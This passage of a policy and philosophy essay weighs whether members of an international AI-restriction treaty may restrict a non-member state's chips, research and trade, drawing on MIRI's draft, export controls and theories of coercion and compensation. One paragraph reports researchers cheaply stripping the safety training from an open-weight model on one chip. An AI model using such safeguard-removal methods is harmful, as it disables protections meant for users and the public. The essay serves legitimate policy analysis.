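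But a small state like Country H can't threaten the United States or China in return, so the deterrence isn't mutual. Deterrence also works badly if nobody has said which projects are threatening. A rival might mistake a hospital's new computing cluster for a secret training programme and attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest clearer rules about escalation, data centres built away from cities, and inspections carried out by AI. Those inspections would need much the same access that Country H has refused to give under the framework. A threat of sabotage may be useful as a backup to a narrow quarantine, but it would work poorly in place of one.

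### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a member that leaves must use its 12-month notice period to move all its clusters above the limit and all its equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, members could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up its chip industry with members' help and then leaves. Such a country could be more dangerous than one that never joined. It would also have agreed to the rule in advance, so members wouldn't be imposing a new obligation on it.

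However, the rule takes more than the country gained by joining. Suppose a state joins with 2,000 chips, buys 8,000 as a member and then leaves. It would lose all 10,000, while Country H, which never joined, would keep its 2,000. A narrower rule would take back only the 8,000, leaving both countries with the same hardware. Members could then treat them alike unless they had evidence that the departing state was planning something.

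The stricter rule might also keep countries out. A government that thinks its successor may want to leave has to consider that the country could then lose its entire data centre. Scher and colleagues mention other safeguards left out of the draft, such as chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. These would require less trust when a country leaves, but they would give other governments power over the hospitals' computing from the day the chips arrived.

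### The case for broad restrictions

The main reason for restricting outsiders so heavily is that a single failure could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down but didn't stop every country that wanted weapons. The world has survived those failures but might not survive one country building superintelligence, so members can't be satisfied with an agreement that works almost everywhere.

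Better training methods are another reason, and they matter more for the choice of measures. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. The invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold on its own. If a dangerous run would take Country H 40 years with today's methods, four years of threefold improvements would cut that to six months, even if Country H bought nothing. In a December 2025 post, MIRI suggested that the rate might be as high as 60-fold a year for catching up with what leading models can already do. At that rate, one year of improvements would cut the 40 years to eight months.

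This is a strong argument for limiting research as well as chips, and for checking every year whether Country H's data centre is still harmless. It gives much less support to an import ban or a visa ban on ordinary citizens, because neither would slow the improvement of training methods. Members could slow it themselves by stopping most of the research. Country H would then have to find better methods largely alone, which MIRI thinks would take a country with little computing power many years.

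Fast enough progress would defeat even broad restrictions. A commenter on MIRI's post about the thresholds thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with 10²⁰ operations, or about 27 hours on one H100. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so members would then need a plan that didn't depend on denying anyone hardware.

MIRI gives further reasons that concern members more than outsiders. A company in a member state could move forbidden research to a country without inspectors. Each outsider also has to be monitored, which costs money and may discourage small countries from joining while there are few members to share the expense. The first problem justifies strict rules for members' own companies, wherever they operate. Saving members money on monitoring is a weak reason to impose a much larger burden on Country H's patients, and it would matter less if monitoring got cheaper.

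### Hosted computing and inspections

Article VI allows the hosted computing in the monitored ban. Non-parties could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for prohibited training. The draft doesn't forbid such rentals, though Scher and colleagues say members could do so if necessary.

At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 2,000 H100s all year would cost Country H about $44 million, or $9 per person. Buying them at the 2025 price would cost about $62 million every few years, plus electricity and staff. Price is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Country H might worry more about sending patients' records abroad, or about members cutting off its hospitals during a dispute. It could reduce both risks by encrypting stored records and renting from several countries under contracts that guarantee medical services.

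If Country H kept its own chips, members would need to know how it used them. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. The data centre could still run a model to translate documents, but a large training run would be impractical. The connections would have to be very slow, since DeepSeek trained V3 on chips whose connections Nvidia had already slowed for the Chinese market.

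Inspectors would have to visit to install the cables and check that nobody had changed them. Members probably couldn't monitor Country H well from outside. Scher and colleagues consider satellites and power measurements very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. For clusters of 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and don't list power measurements. Country H's centre is between these sizes but closer to the smaller one. Measuring its power consumption might show that its chips were in heavy use, but hospital work can cause that too.

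Article VII of the draft would let members protect sensitive sites, such as military data centres, by using more automated checks and giving foreign inspectors less access. Members that accept these terms for their own armed forces should offer them to Country H's hospitals. Scher and colleagues also suggest an arrangement for AI similar to Taiwan's. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. Country H could accept a similar agreement without joining, and members would get most of the information they need.

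AI could make inspections cheaper and less intrusive. The nuclear agency already collects more than a million pieces of encrypted data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. An AI system could review similar records from a data centre, rerun a sample of its jobs and report only whether anyone had broken a rule, so human inspectors would never see a patient's file. Country H would need assurance that the system wasn't copying its data, and members would need assurance that Country H hadn't given it false records. Both sides could examine the software beforehand and seal the machine that ran it.

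Better technology could eventually replace some visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing chips that report their own use securely enough to resist a capable government. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Until such chips exist, hosted computing is the more dependable option because members control the building.

### Dual-use chips and downloadable models

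A narrow quarantine must distinguish dangerous technology from other technology. Scher and colleagues admit that no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, which is one reason they measure total computing capacity. By MIRI's comparison, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of 16 H100s corresponds to 48 to 160 ordinary machines. A university computer room could come close to that limit if its machines were suitable for AI work.

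Even chips that are clearly meant for AI are dual-use. Members could ban missile sales without depriving hospitals of anything, but they can't do the same with AI chips. They have to either restrict how the chips are used, which requires inspections, or restrict the chips themselves and accept the loss of some harmless uses.

Smuggling makes chip restrictions even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That would be enough for 50 to 500 data centres the size of Country H's. If members can't stop this trade, they will be tempted to monitor every shipment of electronics to countries that might resell chips, including many countries that have done nothing wrong.

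Models are even harder to control, because copying them costs almost nothing. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, and their proposal would only prevent large changes to them, through the limit on post-training.

That limit leaves plenty of room for ordinary work. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number in the model that training adjusts) for each word fragment of text. If a hospital in Country H adapted a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion fragments of medical text, it would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than 1/200 of the post-training limit, and Country H's data centre could finish in about nine minutes.

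Harmful changes can be just as small. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for less than $200, using a single chip. No limit on operations can block their work and still allow the hospital's. Restricting Country H's chips will hardly help prevent misuse of existing models, since a criminal anywhere can remove a model's safeguards with one rented chip.

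Restricting training but not use may also no longer be enough. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models didn't seem obviously capable of doing research that would bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved a great deal since then. If downloadable models could do this research, a data centre could become dangerous without training anything, and slow cables wouldn't make it safe. Inspectors would have to look at what Country H's models were doing, which would intrude much more on hospitals. Members should therefore test which models can contribute to such research before deciding how closely to watch the ones in Country H.

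### American export controls and Montana's law

The United States already restricts AI chip exports, but it chooses the targets by country, not by membership of an agreement. It began requiring licences for advanced chips sold to China in October 2022 and extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales to most of the world, though it would still have let an ordinary buyer in most countries import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

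President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default, with conditions that included testing in the United States and a cap on the number of chips.

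These contros have been narrower than MIRI's draft in some respects, since they didn't cover most goods or many countries. But they show how easily a security measure can come to serve other aims. If a chip is too dangerous to sell, taking a share of the revenue doesn't make it safer. Companies also design products around the rules, as Nvidia did with the H800. When officials tighten the limit in response, they may restrict more uses that are harmless. Members who wanted Country H to trust a chip ban would have to show that its terms were based on the danger rather than on their commercial interests.

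Montana's Right to Compute Act, by contrast, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Under the act, which became law in April 2025, any state or local restriction on this ability must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines such an interest as one that the government can't achieve through less restrictive means.

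Montana's law wouldn't protect Country H, and it doesn't bind the federal government, which could still join an agreement and apply it in Montana. But it is a useful comparison because it deals with the same machines. Suppose Montana wanted to apply the 16-chip limit to a university laboratory with 24 H100s. Even with human extinction at stake, the state would have to explain why it couldn't let the laboratory keep the chips under inspection, which is what the draft generally offers members. If members held themselves to Montana's standard with Country H, they would have to explain why they wouldn't replace its broken chips, even though that would leave its computing capacity unchanged.

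## Whether a limited quarantine respects the refusal

A chip ban could meet even Montana's standard and still stop Country H from doing something its government wants to do. Whether the ban respects Country H's refusal depends on what Country H has refused. A government that dislikes paperwork and one that wants to build powerful AI may both decline to sign, but the second would lose far more under the ban.

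### What Country H may be refusing

Country H might object only to membership. Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002, largely to protect its neutrality, yet it voluntarily applied the UN sanctions against Iraq in 1990. Country H might instead reject the framework's authority because it thinks a council of the United States and China has no right to give it orders. It might reject the framework's values, for instance because it thinks faster medical progress is worth more risk. Or it might reject the ban itself and want to train large models.

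| What Country H refuses | What a technology-limited quarantine leaves it | What would override the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | No signature, fees or reports | Restrictions that end only when it signs |
| Authority | No orders from the council | Compulsory visits by the framework's inspectors |
| Values | Freedom to reject them in its laws, schools and press | Demands that it change its laws or teaching |
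| The ban | The chips it already has | The quarantine itself |

A quarantine limited to technology can therefore respect Country H's refusal to join, to accept the members' authority or to share their values. It can't fully respect a refusal to accept the ban, because Country H goes without new chips whether or not it agrees. Members may be right to override that refusal, but they would have to justify doing so by the danger, and they shouldn't tell Country H that they are respecting its decision.

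Members could ask Country H what it objects to. It trains nothing, which suggests that it may not object to the ban, though it might want to keep the option of training. If it objects to the framework's authority, it might still accept inspectors from a neutral country.

### The argument for compatibility

The argument that a limited quarantine respects Country H's refusal to join has three premises: members have no duty to sell dangerous goods to anyone, closing off one option is different from forcing a particular choice, and Country H keeps its other trade, travel and contact. If all three are true, Country H can keep refusing to join and loses only a means of endangering others.

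The premise about trade has support in international law. *Nicaragua v. United States* (International Court of Justice, 1986) mainly concerned American support for rebels against Nicaragua's government, but it also covered economic measures. The United States had stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90%, and banned trade with the country on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they broke the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The Court disagreed, with very little explanation. It held that a state doesn't have to keep trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it to.

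The United States did have such a treaty with Nicaragua, a 1956 agreement that guaranteed freedom of commerce and required a year's notice to end. The United States gave notice only on the day it imposed the embargo. The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo and the American attacks on Nicaraguan territory had undermined the treaty's purpose. The sugar cut did not go far enough to do so. The treaty allowed measures necessary for essential security, but the Court saw no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to American security by May 1985. Members that have promised to trade with Country H would therefore need to check those promises. A notice period would also give Country H's hospitals time to prepare.

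The ruling gives less moral support to a ban by every supplier at once. Nicaragua could still trade with Canada and much of Europe, whereas MIRI thinks no outsider could make the most advanced AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies joined its agreement. A country under such a ban would have nowhere else to buy that hardware. Members that control the whole supply can still refuse to sell dangerous goods, but they need a better reason than a single supplier would to withhold harmless ones.

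The Court also said that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion over choices that a state may make freely, including its foreign policy. Joining a treaty is clearly such a choice. The Court added that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. Country H may therefore stay out of the treaty and, if chips are treated like weapons, keep its chips. It is less clear whether members may use an embargo to pressure it to join. Leiden Law Blog's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* explains that international law prohibits outright only coercion by armed force, but that the rule against intervention contains a more general prohibition.

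In *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, Milanovic (2023) would ask whether the target was free to decide the matter in question, and he warns against defining coercion so that economic measures never count. Coercion that enforces an existing legal obligation is generally not prohibited intervention, though it may break other rules. Members couldn't use this defence for pressuring Country H to join, because Country H has no obligation to do so.

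Milanovic also distinguishes coercion as extortion, which uses harm or a threat of harm to extract a concession, from coercion as control, which deprives a state of the ability to control its own choices. Blocking Country H's farm exports until it signs would be extortion, and disabling its data centre would be control. Refusing to sell it more chips without demanding anything in return doesn't fit either description well.

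### Coercion, compulsion and prevention

*Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercion and compulsion, which helps clarify the premise about forcing a choice. Coercion makes the alternatives extremely unappealing, while compulsion makes them impossible. A large fine for leaving home coerces people to stay inside, and a soldier who blocks the door compels them to.

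If members control every supplier, they compel Country H to go without new chips. Unlike coercion, compulsion doesn't require the holdout to agree to anything, which is an advantage for the holdout even though compulsion sounds harsher. An embargo that lasts until Country H signs coerces it to join by making refusal painful. A technology-limited quarantine can compel Country H to forgo certain chips without pressuring it to join. The compulsion still needs a strong justification, which has to come from the danger.

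Philosophers have debated a similar question about borders. Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that a state coerces the foreigners it keeps out and therefore owes them a say in its border policy. His argument uses Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which requires the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from another person's will. A slave with a generous master might have plenty of good options and no wish to leave, but would still lack independence if the master would whip them for trying to leave. For the same reason, Abizadeh thinks American border controls coerce even Zambians who have never thought of moving to the United States.

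David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls prevent people from doing something, which need not undermine their autonomy. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, illustrates the difference between forcing and preventing with two people holding guns. One demands your wallet, which forces you to do a specific thing. The other forbids you to touch a wallet that isn't yours but lets you do anything else. Miller accepts that prevention reduces freedom and needs some justification, and treats the difference as one of degree. By this reasoning, a chip ban prevents Country H from expanding its data centre but lets it decide what to do instead.

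Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers that laws against murder also rule out one act and leave others open, but are plainly coercive. In Miller's example, Jane tells Peter that she won't come with him if he chooses a particular Thai restaurant. Abizadeh agrees that Jane isn't coercing Peter, but she would be if she threatened to kill or imprison him for going there, even though he could eat at any other restaurant.

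Members who refuse to sell chips are like Jane declining to come to dinner. They may threaten their own exporters with prison, but they don't threaten anyone in Country H with force. Article XII of MIRI's draft is closer to the death threat, because it lets members bomb a data centre to stop a superintelligence project. On Abizadeh's account, that threat would coerce Country H's people even if they never wanted superintelligence, so they would be entitled to a say in the rule. His dispute with Miller therefore matters mainly for the force behind an export ban, rather than for the ban itself.

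In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller doubts that being kept out gives anyone a vote. A university may seriously harm an applicant's prospects by rejecting them, but it owes them fair criteria and proper procedures, not a say in how it is run. If a women-only sports club has guards remove men who keep intruding, the men have no claim to help write its rules. These examples support members' right to decide what they export, but not a right to make rules for Country H's territory, since the university and the club control only their own premises.

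Abizadeh would allow people with more at stake to have more influence, rather than requiring equal votes for everyone, and he leaves open what institutions would give them that influence. Country H could help decide when members may use force against outsiders without joining the rest of the framework.

Mendoza worries mainly that calling a measure preventive makes it look milder than it is. In 1994 the United States began making illegal crossings of its southern border harder and more dangerous to deter migrants. Mendoza cites a 2005 count of at least 3,218 people who died trying to cross over the next decade. The government hadn't forced anyone into the desert, and the migrants could have stayed at home, but that is a poor excuse for the deaths. If patients in Country H died because their hospital couldn't replace a processor, members would have a similarly poor excuse in saying that they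 had closed only one option.

### Threats and offers

Members might say they aren't threatening Country H, only offering to sell it chips if it joins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, philosophers usually count a proposal as a threat rather than an offer if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline. Nozick, in his 1969 essay "Coercion", took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events.

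That phrase can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to be treated. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

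Suppose Country H has been buying 400 chips a year to replace worn-out ones, and members announce that they will sell it 400 a year only if it joins. Compared with the previous year, Country H would be worse off if it refused, so the proposal is a threat. Members could reply that nobody ought to sell AI chips to uninspected data centres, so Country H should have expected none and the proposal is an offer. Nozick's rule uses the baseline that the recipient prefers. Country H would prefer the one in which it keeps buying chips, so the rule would count the proposal as a threat.

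That makes the result depend heavily on Country H's preferences. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether refusing would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and whether they have any reasonable choice but to give in. If 2,000 uninspected chips are too dangerous, members may withhold the replacements, and selling them to a country that joins and accepts inspections is an offer. If replacing broken chips adds no danger that members have good grounds to prevent, withholding replacements to get a signature is a threat, even though the Nicaragua ruling would usually make it lawful. To show that they are making an offer, members must first show that the restriction was justified for some reason other than Country H's refusal.

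A threat can also come to look like an offer over time. After ten years without new chips, Country H would expect none, so the same proposal would look generous compared with the year before. Likewise, a proposal to spare the slave a beating looks generous because he expects one every day.

### When a narrow ban becomes wide

The premise that everything else stays open could become false even if nobody changed the ban. If a group of countries had stopped selling electric generators to outsiders in 1900, the ban would at first have affected most households very little. By 1950 it would have kept outsiders from having refrigerators, modern hospitals and most kinds of factory. If services that depend on AI produce 2% of Country H's income today and 30% in fifteen years, a ban with the same wording could affect a share of its economy fifteen times as large.

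The ban may also spread to other goods. MIRI expects outsiders to face restrictions on inputs and raw materials for the AI supply chain. Data centres use copper, transformers and cooling equipment, which hospitals and factories also need. Each extra restriction might make a hidden data centre slightly harder to build, but together they would begin to resemble a general embargo.

On Raz's account, autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, so members can judge whether a quarantine has gone too far by whether it leaves people with that range. A farmer in Country H who can't get crop advice from the newest AI system still has a reasonable choice of how to farm. A patient who can't get a diagnosis, or a town whose main employer closes, may have lost something that their remaining options don't replace. Miller should accept this test too, since he agrees that prevention undermines autonomy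 when it leaves people with too few worthwhile options.

Hosted computing and exemptions for finished devices would meet many medical and commercial needs. They would work badly for defence, because Country H couldn't safely run its air defences on computers owned by states it might have to fight. MIRI's draft lets members keep military data centres, so members could keep improving their forces with AI that Country H couldn't match, and the quarantine would leave Country H less able to defend itself.

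Members could promise not to attack Country H, but such promises are unreliable. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after receiving security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. A safer arrangement would let Country H own enough computing power for its defence, with connections too slow for a large training run. Country H wouldn't match the leading military powers, but that is already true of many small countries.

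### Living at the members' mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. He calls this domination. A slave is dominated even when the master is kind. Abizadeh notes that this idea is close to Raz's condition of independence. Sandven (2021) uses Pettit's idea in an Oxford doctoral thesis to ask when border control is legitimate.

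Country H could reasonably complain of domination even under a mild quarantine, because members could make it harsher at any time. MIRI's draft lets the technical body change the limits immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, and the change can last for 30 days unless the council objects. Suppose Country H started a week-long training run of 5 × 10²³ operations, half the draft's limit. If the technical body lowered the limit to 10²³ on the third day, members could start treating the run as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though Country H had no vote on the change and perhaps no warning of it.

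Members may need this power, since a new training method could suddenly make smaller runs dangerous. But they could use it in a way that protects outsiders. They could tell Country H about the change, give it a few days to stop, and not count anything it did before the notice as evidence against it. Pettit objects to power over other people only when those people have no way to control it. Published limits and an independent body that hears outsiders' complaints would give Country H some control.

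Joining alone wouldn't solve the problem. As a member, Country H would still be subject to limits that the United States and China could block or shape, and it would have to clear out its data centre if it later left.

Concern about domination also counts against hosted computing, which otherwise looks like the gentlest option. Country H could rent more computing than it could own, but the members that rented it out could switch it off. Miglino (2021) argues more generally that having many options isn't enough for autonomy if a person is still subject to someone else's will. Country H might reasonably prefer owning 2,000 chips with slow connections to renting 5,000. If both arrangements meet the members' level of protection, the members should let Country H choose.

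Country H has a stronger claim to a hearing than an ordinary customer because it would depend on a single coalition that had agreed on terms. Every country depends on others for something, such as fuel or medicines, but most buyers of fuel can turn to a rival seller if one cuts them off.

### Safe, or signed up?

The condition for lifting the restrictions shows most clearly whether members are restricting Country H for being dangerous or for refusing to join. Suppose Country H fitted slow connections in its data centre and let inspectors from a neutral country check them, and members' own experts agreed that the remaining risk was below 0.1% a year. If the condition is safety, members should then sell it replacement chips and lift any other restrictions that the danger no longer justifies. They could still limit the growth of its data centre, as they limit their own. If the condition is joining,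 the restrictions continue until Country H signs, even though signing wouldn't change anything in the data centre.

Emery ordered William Smith held until he accepted vaccination, which at least would have made Smith safer. Signing a treaty offers less protection. Libya belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while it was trying to build a bomb. A rule that lifts restrictions on countries once they join a treaty can therefore free a dangerous member while still restricting a safe country that hasn't joined. The Montreal Protocol did better by exempting non-parties that followed its rules.

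Even if the quarantine is meant to end once Country H is shown to be safe, members could make that condition meaningless by accepting only proof that requires membership. If only the framework's inspectors can certify Country H, and they visit only members, Country H has to join to be released. To prevent this, members would have to say in advance what other evidence they would accept.

MIRI's post on states outside its agreement mixes the two conditions. MIRI writes, "Remaining outside the agreement should be economically costly." Some of the costs it proposes, such as denying outsiders AI chips, also reduce a danger, while others are meant to change a government's mind. MIRI thinks economic incentives and access to AI technology could bring in most countries with many advanced chips, because those countries depend on trade with the United States or China. If that didn't work, MIRI would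 turn to sanctions and visa bans.

MIRI gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. Neither example shows that a country should be penalized merely for refusing to join an agreement. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after its first nuclear test in October 2006, more than three years after it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran was a member of the treaty, so its case does not involve refusal to join. South Sudan, which has stayed out of the treaty without seeking a bomb, has faced no nuclear sanctions.

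Members could distinguish measures that protect them from measures that pressure Country H to join by asking whether they would keep each measure if Country H were barred from joining. They would probably still limit the growth of its data centre, since an outsider with 50,000 chips would be dangerous whether or not it could join. They would have no safety reason to keep a visa ban on ordinary citizens or an import ban on a harmless translation service.

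A measure that passes can still encourage Country H to join, and that is acceptable. Exposed students in South Carolina could avoid quarantine by getting vaccinated promptly, but those who refused returned to school when the incubation period ended.

### The free-rider defence

MIRI wants to put countries that refuse at a disadvantage mainly because they could otherwise benefit from members' restraint without sharing the burden. Members would give up dangerous research and pay for monitoring, and Country H would be safer as a result. Companies that expected to lose customers to cheaper rivals in nonmember countries would also lobby their governments not to join. MIRI fears that this reluctance to join would spread.

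Many philosophers think that people who benefit from a shared effort owe a fair contribution to it. Nozick disagreed, at least when people haven't asked for the benefit. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He argued that even if you have enjoyed listening, you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. George Klosko replied that this may be true of entertainment but not of goods that nearly everyone needs, such as national defence. Protection from a worldwide catastrophe is such a good, so Country H can't reject the free-rider argument just because it never asked for protection.

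But Country H may already be contributing, because it isn't building dangerous AI, and that is the most important thing the framework asks of any country. If it also let others check this, it would mainly avoid membership fees and a share of the monitoring costs. These savings are real but small compared with what it would lose under an embargo. The free-rider argument is much stronger against an outsider that trains models members have given up, or that sells cheap services by skipping safety checks.

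Even then, members could remove the advantage without a ban. Suppose members' companies charge $100 for an AI service, including $2 for safety checks, so companies in Country H can charge $98. A $2 import charge would make competition fair, and members could waive it for any company that passed the same checks. An import ban would cost Country H the whole sale. Since the charge would protect members' companies equally well, the ban's extra burden would only push Country H towards joining.

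MIRI could reply that too few countries will join if outsiders are left alone as long as they behave safely. This is a serious concern, particularly in the early years, when few members share the cost of monitoring. But members can attract others with benefits that outsiders have no claim to. MIRI suggests access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work, technical help for poorer countries, and having wealthier members pay more of the costs. Members could also offer a vote on the limits. Country H would be no worse off than before if it turned these benefits down.

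In an emergency, so much may depend on a country's membership, for example because it makes most of the world's AI chips, that members feel justified in forcing it to join. They would then be overriding its refusal and would need to meet the much higher standard for doing so. Country H has one data centre and no chip industry, so its membership is not nearly that important.

### Communities that reject the technology

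Some communities refuse the technology as well as any agreement about it. The North Sentinelese, perhaps 50 to 200 people on a small Indian island in the Bay of Bengal, have resisted nearly all contact with outsiders. Indian law forbids people to approach the island, partly because the islanders may have little immunity to common diseases. The ban resembles a quarantine, except that it restricts outsiders to protect the islanders.

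The North Sentinelese have no chips, no electricity supply and no means of training a model, so nobody could have a safety reason to restrict them under an AI framework. They haven't refused the framework in any ordinary sense, since nobody has been able to explain it to them. Members shouldn't use the islanders' silence as a reason to contact them, and should keep data centres and monitoring equipment off the island.

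The Amish are a harder case because they live among other people and decide for themselves which technology to use. About 400,000 Amish people, nearly all in the United States and Canada, belong to Christian communities that judge new devices partly by their effect on family and church life. Most won't connect their homes to the public electricity grid, but many use batteries or solar panels, and the rules vary between congregations. An Amish congregation that refused to use AI would already be doing more than the framework required. Banning AI chip sales to it would barely burden its members, but it wouldn't protect anyone either.

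American law has already dealt with a free-rider problem involving the Amish. Many of them object to Social Security, the public pension and insurance system, because they think the church should support its own members. Since 1965, self-employed Amish people have been able to claim an exemption from the tax if they give up the benefits. An AI framework couldn't copy that bargain exactly, because nobody can give up protection from a worldwide catastrophe. It could still excuse such communities from programmes they object to, such as compulsory AI monitoring of their homes, because leaving them out would create no danger.

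Their exemption should depend on what they do, not who they are. If an Amish farmer leased a field to a company that built a data centre with 2,000 H100s, inspectors should treat the building like any other data centre of that size and leave the neighbouring farm alone.

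## Compensation, review and release

Members who restrict a holdout only because it might be dangerous may owe it compensation. Nozick argued for this kind of compensation in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which imagines people living without a government. Most of them hire an agency to protect their rights, and one agency comes to dominate the area. A few, whom Nozick calls independents, refuse to join and keep catching and punishing wrongdoers themselves. The agency's clients worry that an independent will punish the wrong person.

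### Nozick's independents

In Nozick's argument, outsiders fall into three groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains. Outlaws mean to violate other people's rights, or recklessly endanger them, and the agency may simply stop them. Harmless outsiders are about as careful as the agency itself, so it has no grounds for interfering with them. Risky outsiders use methods dangerous enough to give the agency's clients a grievance, but not dangerous enough for the agency to stop these outsiders without compensating them.

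Nozick proposes a principle of compensation for risky outsiders. The agency may forbid an action that only might harm others, but it must make up for the disadvantage this causes. The principle covers actions that most people perform and that matter in their lives. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy, who might have a seizure at the wheel or might drive safely for years. Roark (2007), in *Nozick’s Failed Defense of the Just State*, assigns figures to this example. If driving is worth $13,000 a year to an ordinary person and a car costs $8,000 a year to run, those who forbid the driver to drive owe $5,000 a year. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

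Nozick argues that the agency may have a right to forbid the risky action only if it pays compensation. He is answering the objection that the agency either has the right to forbid the action, and so owes nothing for using it, or lacks the right, and so should leave the independent alone even if it is willing to pay. Governments often act on conditional rights like this. During Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, officials could slaughter healthy animals on farms near an outbreak, but they had to pay the farmers the animals' value.

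Nozick's answer didn't satisfy critics, including the philosopher Jeffrey Paul, who restated the dilemma by arguing that stopping a method that violates rights is simply self-defence, while stopping one that doesn't is itself a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the difficulty to two ways of protecting a right. A property rule forbids others to interfere with what is yours unless you agree, while a liability rule lets them interfere as long as they cover your loss. Nozick's answer needs the liability rule, but later in the book he relies on property rules to argue against taking people's earnings. He even writes that a system of paying for unwanted interference uses people as means.

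Roark's complaint is about authority. He imagines a world of twelve people in which Tina and ten neighbours appoint her sheriff and one man refuses. Roark's anarchist says the eleven have no more right to impose their rules on the man than he has to impose his on them. If that is correct, paying him doesn't give them that right, because he never agreed to sell.

The foot-and-mouth example shows that a right to interfere can depend on payment, so the dilemma isn't decisive. But the British government already had authority over the farmers, whereas members have none over Country H and can't gain it by paying compensation. They therefore need a separate justification for restricting Country H, such as self-defence or easy rescue. Once they have one, compensation makes the restriction fairer.

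Country H belongs with the risky outsiders for now. It has done nothing to make it an outlaw, but members can't tell whether it is harmless without seeing inside its data centre. Nozick's agency has the same problem, because it may have to monitor independents to find out which are careful. Under his standard for harmlessness, members would have no grounds for treating Country H's data centre more strictly than their own if neutral inspectors found it no more dangerous.

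### What members would owe Country H

On Nozick's view, a company that declines to sell chips to Country H owes it nothing, because the company has only kept its own goods. But a framework forbids every company in its territory to sell, including those that want Country H's business. If members control the whole supply, Country H's hospitals lose their computing just as they would if members had prohibited it, so it's reasonable to apply the principle of compensation.

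Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, distinguishes three amounts that members might owe, which can be very far apart. Suppose a chip ban has lasted long enough for all of Country H's chips to wear out. The data centre provided services worth $50 million a year. Replacing 400 chips a year cost about $12.5 million, and electricity and staff cost another $7.5 million, so the country's net loss is $30 million a year. Its government also liked having its own computers and would have wanted at least $100 million a year to give them up. Members would have paid up to $2 billion a year to be rid of the danger.

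| Standard | What it pays for | Owed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for disadvantage | The loss of an ordinary, important activity | $30 million |
| Full compensation | Everything the government thinks it has lost | $100 million |
| Market compensation | The price both sides would have reached by bargaining | $100 million to $2 billion |

On Handfield's reading of Nozick, people owe market compensation when they benefit from having the other person there to trade with, as shoppers benefit from a shop. Members get no such benefit from Country H's data centre, and would be at least as safe if nobody had built it. Members would owe nothing to a country that assembled chips only to be paid to stop. Country H built its data centre for its hospitals and translators, so it falls between these two cases, and members owe it compensation for disadvantage.

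Members could provide computing instead of cash. Renting 2,000 H100s would cost about $44 million a year at the price used earlier. Country H could contribute the $20 million it no longer spends on its own data centre, and members could pay the remaining $24 million. This is less than the $30 million they would pay in cash, and it goes directly to the patients who would otherwise lose their service. The $24 million comes to about 1.4 cents per person in the United States and China.

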